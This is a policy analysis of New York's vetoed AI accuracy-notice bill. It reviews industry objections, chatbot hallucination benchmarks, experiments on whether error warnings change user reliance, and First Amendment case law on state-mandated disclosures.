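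If each employee counted as one instance, an employer that forgot the notice on a tool for 500 employees could have faced a penalty of up to $500,000. The Business Council wanted the bill limited to consumer-facing systems, arguing that internal tools typically pose no risk to consumers. That is often true, but an insurance clerk who relies on a chatbot's wrong summary of a policy can harm the policyholder. Still, internal tools were a reasonable candidate for an exception, because an employer can train its staff and check their work, which a company cannot do with members of the public. The AI companion law includes such an exception in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), which also counts as a "user" only someone in New York using the companion for personal purposes.

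Many banks' customer-service bots only match a customer's question to an answer that an employee wrote in advance. The bill did not apply to these bots because they generate nothing. A bot that uses a language model to compose its replies would have needed a notice, even if it took the customer's balance directly from the bank's records. The American Fintech Council worried that customers would then distrust correct information about their accounts and payments. A bank could have reduced that risk by, for example, explaining in the notice that balances come from its records while the AI writes the explanations. The bill allowed such wording as long as the notice still told customers that the system's outputs may be inaccurate.

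The council also said the bill duplicated existing regulation and might conflict with it, but did not name a rule that already requires an accuracy notice or one that would forbid it. Banks must follow many rules on disclosures, privacy and deceptive practices, but a bank can normally warn customers that its chatbot makes mistakes and still obey a ban on deceiving them. The council's better point is that a bot with a narrow task, tested for it and supervised by a regulator, is less likely to mislead people than a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

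It called for any future bill to exempt ordinary customer-service, productivity and internal tools that other laws already regulate. The AI companion law has similar exemptions, but not all of them would suit a law about accuracy. One covers systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency or for research and technical assistance. That exemption makes sense in the companion law because people are unlikely to see a research assistant as a friend, but in an accuracy law it would exempt many of the tools that people rely on most for facts.

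## What accuracy notices do for users

Several of the largest chatbots already display a notice much like the one A3411-B would have required, and researchers have tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's. In most experiments, general warnings about AI errors changed people's decisions little or not at all. A few experiments found a benefit, in settings where the warning was hard to miss and people could check the AI's answer by looking or reasoning for themselves.

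### What chatbots already display

Vanel's office found in 2024 that not all chatbots warned users consistently, but on-screen notices are now common. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short line at the bottom of the chat screen as the usual format in general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have carried similar lines, and Meta says its chatbot has too, but WXXI News reported that Grok's main screen had none at the time of the veto. The bill would therefore have mattered most to people using Grok, or a smaller product or company website whose chatbot had no notice.

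ChatGPT's notice also does slightly more than the bill required by telling people to check important information. Advice on what to do can make a warning more effective. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages meant to frighten people into acting worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger.

### How much error rates differ

The same accuracy notice can appear under the answers of very different AI systems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures part of the difference with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which penalizes wrong guesses but not admissions of ignorance.

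In Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate," at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Other leading models guess far more often. The firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026) and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026), both at maximum effort.

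The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it did not answer correctly. A rate of 50 percent therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent, even though only a tenth of its answers were wrong.

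Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus answers more questions correctly, but it also makes almost four times as many false statements because it declines to answer less often.

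Even these shares overstate the errors that people see in ordinary use. The questions are hard by design, and the firm removed those that had become too easy for current models. The test measures what a model can recall, so a chatbot that looks up the answer online should do better. Models have also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three of the models it had tried were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a hard question correctly.

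A notice saying that outputs "may be inaccurate" is true of both Carbon and Opus, and would still be true of a model that made one error in 10,000 answers. It tells people that errors are possible, but not how common they are, which subjects are risky or whether the answer on the screen is wrong. The bill would have let companies add such details but gave them no reason to. The notice also doesn't reward a company for reducing its error rate.

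The notice could still be useful to people who don't know that chatbots make things up, since they have the most to learn from a warning. Among people who had seen only a generic notice, Zhou and colleagues found that those with less understanding of language models trusted them more and were more confident that they could judge when to rely on them.

People also can't count on learning from experience how reliable a chatbot is, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistants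 persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenant's rights or a legislator's record usually gets no such feedback, which supports the sponsors' view that people need to be told about the problem. But a general notice doesn't tell users which answers are wrong, which is what helped these participants.

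### Experiments with a general notice

Kıyak and colleagues ran the most direct test of ChatGPT's own notice. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, favoring the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw the notice, prominently displayed. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the notice and 15.9 percent with it.

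The trial found no sign of an effect, but it could easily have missed one. The students seldom followed the AI's advice even without a warning, so the notice had little room to make them more cautious. The results were also too imprecise to rule out the notice halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, the trial could not show whether a notice helps people reject advice that is plainly wrong.

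For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They divided 603 American adults into six groups of about 100. One group read the article with ChatGPT's notice after it, another read the article without the notice, and a control group read about something else.

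The article shifted readers' views toward its position whether or not they saw the notice. The researchers calculated that the data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect on those views as if it had one. The notice also did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, although the evidence on that point was weaker. The topic may have made the notice less effective, because the article argued for a contested economic theory that readers could not settle by looking up a fact.

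Both studies probably understate the effect of a first warning. Many people in the groups without a notice must have used ChatGPT before and seen the same line there, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing a familiar sentence again. A notice on Grok or a shop's chatbot might be the first that some users see. Still, most people who try a new chatbot have used another one, so the studies may not understate the effect by much.

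*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a more encouraging result. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being correct. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time.

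One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. For another group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. A third group saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
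|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that improved both figures. Neither improvement was clearly significant by itself, but together they made people better at telling good advice from bad, by a margin that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. That is modest evidence, because the researchers compared three interventions on several measures, so one such result could easily be luck. The reminder also did not produce significantly more correct final answers. In the bean jar task, it made people follow the advice less overall without making them significantly better at choosing when to follow it.

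The clearest benefit appeared in an experiment that did not use a chatbot. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 198 people to imagine they were clinicians and classify pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each picture and was always wrong about one kind. Before starting, about half the participants saw a screen warning that AI systems can make wrong recommendations.

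People who had seen the warning made errors on about 17 percent of the pictures that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30 percent for those who had not. After the AI's help ended, people still repeated its mistake on their own, but those who had seen the warning did so half as often. In a follow-up experiment, the warning again gave some protection, although people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

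The warning in that study also raised awareness of AI errors. Afterward, 93 percent of the people who had seen the warning reported noticing errors by the AI, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. Raising awareness was one of Vanel's aims. He told City & State in 2024 that he wanted people to understand that AI systems are "not perfect".

A line under a text box should not be expected to have the same effect. Vicente and Matute put their warning on a separate screen at the start, where people could hardly miss it. Their participants could also catch the AI's mistakes by looking at the colors in the picture. A person who asks a chatbot for a drug dose cannot tell from the answer whether the number is wrong. They have to check another source, and a warning helps only if it prompts them to do that.

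Stronger warnings do not reliably help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some people were told to stay skeptical and check every piece of an AI's advice. Only one showed a benefit. Across all four, performance did not improve and if anything became slightly worse.

Evidence on the effect of disclaimers in medical chatbots is limited. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the study cannot separate the effect of the disclaimers because the replies also differed in accuracy and tone. It shows more clearly that people noticed many, but not all, of the errors without help. For example, 36 percent agreed that an inaccurate reply about a headache with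 disturbed vision was accurate.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. That seems right, but a notice costs almost nothing to display, so it could be worth having even if it led only a few users in a thousand to check an important answer. Experiments with a few hundred people cannot detect an effect that small.

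### Warnings that point to something specific

A general notice leaves people to decide which answers to check. Companies could help them decide, and several ways of doing so look more promising than a general notice.

Some of the best evidence is for links to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a large experiment to separate the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a chatbot's answers. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that visibly contradicted themselves. Links probably help because users can check the answer in seconds, while an explanation can make an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

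Describing a system's particular weaknesses may help too. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more of an AI's errors, in three kinds of task, after reading where it tended to fail. A notice of this kind for a chatbot like Meta's in 2024 might have warned that the chatbot could invent scandals about people who are not famous. Someone reading the false harassment stories would have learned much more from that than from "may be inaccurate". But the company would have had to know about the weakness first, and to revise the notice with each new model.

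Correcting particular claims also works, though it is hard to do at scale. In a second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues followed another misleading article with a short statement that fact-checkers had found its evidence largely incorrect. This reduced the article's influence modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. When readers also saw a passage beforehand about why AI systems invent facts, the researchers could no longer detect any influence. The passage alone lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A company cannot offer corrections like this for every answer, because if it could identify the false statements automatically, it could remove them instead.

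Highlighting uncertain words is easier to automate, but it has a drawback. In the logic experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw highlights rejected more wrong advice but also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. The highlights marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, rather than claims that were likely to be false. A word in a true sentence can have a low probability because a synonym would fit just as well, and a false sentence can be made up entirely of high-probability words.

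A detailed notice is not enough to change what users do. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which some writers saw notices about particular ways AI changes people's writing, such as making their political opinions seem more extreme. About 23 percent of writers without a notice edited the AI's version, and none of the notices reliably changed that rate. The researchers concluded that people probably didn't accept the distortions out of ignorance. The writers may have decided that clearer prose was worth the distortion.

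Zhou and colleagues tested much longer warnings about health information. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the generic line "AI can make mistakes". The rest first read a series of cards that described particular risks and gave examples. The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general ones. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment shows that a detailed warning has more effect than a generic one, but it can't show whether the generic one has any effect, because every group saw a notice.

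All the participants saw the same ChatGPT answers, which the researchers did not grade for accuracy, so it is also unclear whether lower trust reflected better judgment. The researchers also made people wait five seconds on each card, which few companies would want to require of their customers.

### Do people stop noticing the warning?

Opponents told Hochul that users would soon ignore the notice, a tendency known as warning fatigue. The American Fintech Council gave no evidence for this in its letter. CCIA (2026) cited one study of privacy notices on websites and one of medical alarms.

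The privacy study, *(Un)informed Consent* by Utz and colleagues (2019), examines the banners that ask visitors to European websites to accept tracking. It describes people as tired of these banners, but its experiments varied the banners' position, choices and wording, not how many times someone had seen one. Unlike an accuracy notice, consent banners often cover part of the page and require a click, so people have a reason to dismiss them quickly. Many also use deceptive wording and design to steer people toward accepting, as *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) points out. A hurried click on "accept" may therefore reflect impatience or manipulation as much as fatigue.

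CCIA's other source, by Chen Shaoru and colleagues (2023), reviews research on what contributes to alarm fatigue among nurses. Hospital alarms are loud, they interrupt other work, and many need no response. Nurses who hear enough of these unnecessary alarms may react slowly to one that matters, which can harm patients.

A static line under a chat box does not interrupt users or require a response, so it does not burden them as an alarm does. But people may well stop noticing it even sooner. An alarm signals to a nurse that something has changed, while the line looks the same under correct and false answers. Since most answers to everyday questions are right, users learn that they can usually ignore the line without harm.

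Computer security warnings are another useful comparison. Most studies that measure how people respond to these warnings have found that users dismiss them more often than they should, according to *I'm trying not to get hacked*. Some researchers blame repeated exposure, but others have found that people misunderstand the warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people take an AI system's admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. This remains speculative, because Spearing and colleagues did not find that ChatGPT's notice raised trust.

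The experiments on AI notices reveal little about fatigue because they were short. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes, and Vicente and Matute's took about 14 minutes on average. Bo and colleagues doubted that the benefit of their reminder would last, and suggested that disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed ChatGPT and Claude users over a longer period, with a browser extension that warned them about specific risks as they chatted. It recommends reducing redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. Other changes from week to week may explain part of its results.

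A warning may not have to stay on screen to work. In Vicente and Matute's study, people saw the warning only once, and its effect did not measurably fade over the 60 pictures they classified with the AI's help. A notice on its own screen at the start of a conversation might therefore work better than a permanent line of gray text. The bill would have allowed either, provided the notice was clear and conspicuous.

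Warning fatigue is thus a good reason to expect the notice to do little for regular users, but a weaker reason to think it would do harm. New users would still see it before they got used to it, and a line that people ignore does them almost no harm. The American Fintech Council made a more serious claim, that routine notices would lead people to disregard a warning even where a targeted one might be important. This could happen if routine and targeted warnings looked alike, but none of these experiments tested it.

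### Do notices cause needless distrust?

The council also worried that customers who heed the notice would distrust correct information. This is compatible with the claim about fatigue, since some customers could ignore a notice while others take it too seriously. But the experiments offer little support for the worry about distrust.

In Bo and colleagues' study, people who saw the reminder followed correct advice on the logic questions at least as often as people who did not see it. In Vicente and Matute's study, the warning reduced errors on the pictures that the AI got wrong. On equally difficult pictures that the AI got right, people made mistakes about 6 percent of the time with or without the warning. The students in Kıyak and colleagues' study were already reluctant to accept the AI's advice, and the notice did not make them more reluctant.

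There are some signs that notices can cause needless distrust. In the bean jar task, the reminder led people to adjust their estimates less toward the advice, whether it was good or bad. The risk cards that Zhou and colleagues tested made people less likely to prefer chatbots over web searches for medical questions, but did not reduce their preference for chatbots when they wanted companionship. These results suggest that long or forceful warnings are more likely to cause needless distrust than the single sentence the bill required.

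None of these studies tested a bank's customer-service bot, so the council could still be right about its own members' products. A customer who doubts a correct balance can usually confirm it in a minute on the account page, though it would be expensive for the bank if thousands of customers phoned to check. For a general-purpose chatbot, catching a wrong drug dose seems worth a few unnecessary checks.

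All three interventions that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate the AI's advice as less helpful, including the reminder that seemed to improve their decisions on the logic questions. A company that wants people to like its chatbot therefore has a reason to keep its notice small, even if a more prominent one would serve users better.

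## How courts judge notices that the state requires

Judges decide what kind of speech a required notice is before they consider what it achieves, because the kind of speech determines how much the state has to prove. That decision usually determines who wins, so a court can uphold a notice that few people heed or strike down one that works.

### Choosing the test

Courts start from strict scrutiny when a law tells a company what to say, because such a law controls the content of the company's speech. The state must show that the law is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass this test, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

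To get a milder test, the state has to persuade the court that the required speech is commercial. The core of commercial speech is a proposal to buy or sell something, as in an advertisement, but courts also consider whether the speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. For commercial speech, most courts apply the lenient Zauderer test if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, and intermediate scrutiny otherwise.

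If a state required bakeries to list allergens on cake boxes, courts would apply the Zauderer test because the list is commercial, factual and uncontroversial. If the state instead made bakeries print on the box that sugar is ruining the nation's health, courts would apply at least intermediate scrutiny because that statement is a disputed opinion. They would apply strict scrutiny to a law that forced a newspaper to publish the same opinion in its editorial column.

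| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer test | The notice is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Either side can win |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

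Much of the practical difference between the tests is in the evidence the state needs. Under the Zauderer test, a legislature's reasonable belief that a fact will help consumers can be enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has to show that the law advances its goal, so experiments on whether people respond to notices become important.

Judges differ in how they choose a test. Some start with intermediate scrutiny and, if the law survives it, never decide whether the milder Zauderer test applied. A minority would use Zauderer only for notices that correct misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has never applied it to anything else. If that view prevailed, many ordinary product labels would be harder to defend in court.

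### Where the tests come from

Intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech comes from a New York case, *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission*. During the energy shortages of the 1970s, the state's utility regulator banned electric companies from advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. In 1980 the Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it. The Court still struck down the ban as too broad, because it covered even advertisements for efficient equipment that might have reduced total energy use.

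Judges still use the test on laws that restrict what companies tell their customers. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal trial court in Manhattan temporarily blocked a New York provision that bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of certain software. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, though she called it a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026).

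The lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The advertisement did not mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving out a fact. It also reasoned that requiring a disclosure interferes with the advertiser less than a ban would.

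*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) made the lenient Zauderer test harder to rely on. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for the clinics, 5 to 4. It refused to apply the test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

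California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. That was a plain fact about the centers, but the Court found the requirement too burdensome even if the lenient test applied. The centers had to put the notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages in some counties, and the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it. The Court added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly that statement applies.

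### New York's pricing notice

Judges in New York have recently been more willing to uphold disclosure laws than the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. New York judges may consider the Ninth Circuit's rulings but need not follow them. New York's federal trial courts must follow the Second Circuit, which hears their appeals.

One of those laws, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, requires a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to state near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued Attorney General James over the law. In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff of the Manhattan court dismissed the case because he saw no violation even if the retailers' factual allegations were true.

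Rakoff held that the Zauderer test applied because the notice was factual. A business has to display it only when it has used personal data to set the price, so the statement is "necessarily accurate", he wrote in the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*. The retailers argued that a literally true statement can still mislead, and that this one suggested their prices were exploitative or dangerous.

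The retailers relied on a Ninth Circuit case about the weedkiller glyphosate. California had wanted a warning that the chemical was "known" to cause cancer. The state's statute gave "known" a special legal meaning, but ordinary shoppers would have thought it meant that scientists agreed, which they did not. Rakoff found no comparable word in the pricing notice. The retailers objected to "algorithm" and "personal data", but they had not shown that either term's meaning in the notice differed from its everyday meaning.

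Retailers' unwillingness to display the notice did not alone make it controversial. In 2009 the Second Circuit had upheld a New York City rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts, although the restaurants objected to singling out calories from other facts about food. Rakoff reasoned that a store that uses personalized pricing can hardly dispute that it does, even though people may disagree about whether the practice is fair. The store is also free to tell customers why it thinks the practice is good for them.

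Rakoff also rejected the argument that the Zauderer test covers only notices that correct a deceptive advertisement. In the Second Circuit, the test also covers notices of facts that matter to a purchase and that a seller has omitted. A state cannot require a disclosure just to satisfy curiosity, but this one alerts shoppers that others may be seeing a different price.

Bloomberg Law's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Law Decision Provides Map for Compliance* drew the lesson for legislators that courts may uphold notices that accurately describe a business practice, avoid moral judgments and are proportionate to the state's goal. That is a fair reading of Rakoff's opinion, but a higher court may rule differently. The retailers appealed later that month, as MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025) reported. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix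 for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) is dated 7 January, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) followed on 10 February.

Outside groups argued on both sides. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free-market causes, argued that Rakoff had used the wrong test and that the state had shown no harm to the public (WLF, *National Retail Federation v. James*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the court that the First Amendment does not stop New York from requiring the notice (EPIC, 2026). The Second Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

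The notice requirement is in force in the meantime. The attorney general must first send a business a letter and give it time to correct the problem, according to Mondaq's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is In Effect*. She can seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation only if the business fails to do so. Neither the act nor the accuracy bill defines what counts as a single violation.

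### One reporting law, two answers

New York and California passed nearly identical laws on social media, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. The laws require large platforms to report to the state on their terms of service, the rules users agree to. A platform must say whether its rules define categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and provide any definitions. It must also describe how it enforces those rules and provide statistics.

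X Corp., which runs the social network X, challenged California's law first. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the required reports were not commercial speech, because a company that discloses whether it defines "hate speech" also reveals whether it thinks the category should be defined and prohibited. It therefore applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed to a settlement that blocked the contested requirements (Belanger, 2025, *X sues to block copycat NY content moderation law after California win*).

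X then sued New York over what it called a "carbon copy" of the California law. Judge John Cronan, also of the Manhattan court, dismissed the challenge in *X Corp. v. James* on 26 August 2026. He considered the reports commercial because a platform's rules are part of the terms on which it deals with its users. He distinguished the law from one that would demand the company's opinions about those rules or its reasons for adopting them.

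Cronan also drew on the calorie case. A restaurant uses judgment in deciding what to cook, but the number of calories in the dish is still a fact. Likewise, X uses judgment in writing its rules, but what they contain is a fact. According to Mondaq's summary, he held that a policy can be controversial even when the fact that it exists is not. Otherwise, he reasoned, almost any disclosure requirement could fail, since people can object to almost anything a company discloses.

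Cronan's reading fits the text of the law better, because a platform can comply by copying from its existing rules. The Ninth Circuit's concern is still understandable, since the state chose the categories and a platform that reports having no policy on racism can expect pressure to adopt one. X is likely to appeal, and if the Second Circuit agrees with Cronan, the conflict between the two appeals courts would give the Supreme Court a reason to hear the case.

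### Training-data summaries

The most closely watched AI disclosure case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, sued over the law on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries.

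On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continues. To get one, a challenger must normally show that it is likely to win. Bernal found that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use or trust. Someone with a medical question, for example, may want to know whether a model's training data included medical information.

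xAI argued that the law was really an attempt to influence its models' views by exposing supposed bias in the data. Bernal was not persuaded. The passage about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the law itself regulated what models produce.

Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test. The Supreme Court had rarely applied Zauderer beyond misleading advertisements, and a summary of training data was further removed from that setting than most disclosures. Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI could still win with evidence that the summaries do little for consumers or that the state demanded more than it needed. In the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, Bernal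 saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would succeed, though not a likelihood.

Bernal and Rakoff applied different tests to disclosures that both considered factual. A state defending a disclosure law before a judge who shares Bernal's caution needs evidence that the information is useful, even if nobody disputes that it is true.

xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, an objection that critics of New York's accuracy bill raised in milder form. Bernal agreed that "high-level summary" was not entirely clear by itself, but the list of topics explained it. He also pointed out that xAI, which complained that the law did not define "dataset", had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

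The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, two days before Hochul's veto. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions in favor of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November.

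xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other AI disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act. Such a ruling would not bind New York judges, but companies would certainly cite it there. A narrow ruling is also possible, because the court only has to decide whether Bernal was right to deny temporary relief.

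### Facts about other people, and forecasts

States have more trouble defending laws that require a company to disclose something other than facts about its own business. In August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats share customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and orders with restaurants. The city had passed the law in 2021 to help restaurants recover from the pandemic and build closer relationships with diners.

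All three judges agreed that the law compelled speech unlawfully. The Daily Record's *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional, appeals court rules* reported that it forced the apps to disclose information about their customers, not just about their services. The law also assumed that customers agreed to share their details unless they refused with each order. Judge Richard Wesley wrote that the city could have let willing customers opt in, which would have been much less burdensome. The decision matters for New York's other disclosure laws because it binds the state's federal trial judges, unlike the rulings by Rakoff and Cronan.

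The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One law requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. A divided panel let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These are facts about the company that can matter to investors, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

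But the panel found that the state probably could not require reports on the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers. Those emissions come from the conduct of independent businesses, and California had no evidence that reporting them would reduce them. The panel also objected to the second law, which requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change (revenue threshold from Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court did not treat these reports as commercial speech because they would force companies to make subjective predictions on a politically disputed subject.

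A company can measure the fuel it burned last year, but it has to guess how a warmer climate will affect its profits. This distinction between measurement and judgment also helps explain the cases on pricing notices and training data. It is less useful for a general warning of risk, which may be well supported by evidence without reporting a measurement.

### Health warnings on social media

Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than about those that only explain how it works. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld an ordinance in Berkeley, California, requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Later panels of that court rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists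 disagreed about the danger.

Colorado tested the limits on notices a state can require with a law on social media and children. Platforms had to show a pop-up to users who gave their age as under 18, either after an hour of use in a day or when they used the platform between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to return every 30 minutes. Platforms could write it themselves, but it had to explain how social media affects young people's brains and health, using peer-reviewed research or sources the state had collected.

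NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok's parent company, sued to stop the Colorado law. State senator Judy Amabile, who sponsored the bill, called it a "very modest proposal" that platforms could carry out cheaply. CPR News' *Social media giants sue to stop Colorado regulation* (2025) also quoted child psychiatrist Joel Stoddard, who said the research showed a very small but real average effect. NetChoice called the science highly controversial.

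On 6 November 2025, in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a federal judge blocked Colorado's warning requirement. The judge held that the warnings were not commercial speech because they went far beyond proposing a transaction and made companies give an opinion on how social media affects children's health. Colorado argued that platforms earn their money from advertising, but the judge compared a platform's selection of posts to a newspaper's editorial page, which does not become commercial speech just because the paper sells advertisements.

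The law failed strict scrutiny because Colorado had less restrictive options. The state could have informed children itself or encouraged platforms to do so voluntarily. That reasoning would defeat almost any required notice, since a state can nearly always publish its own message. The outcome therefore depended mainly on the decision that the speech was not commercial.

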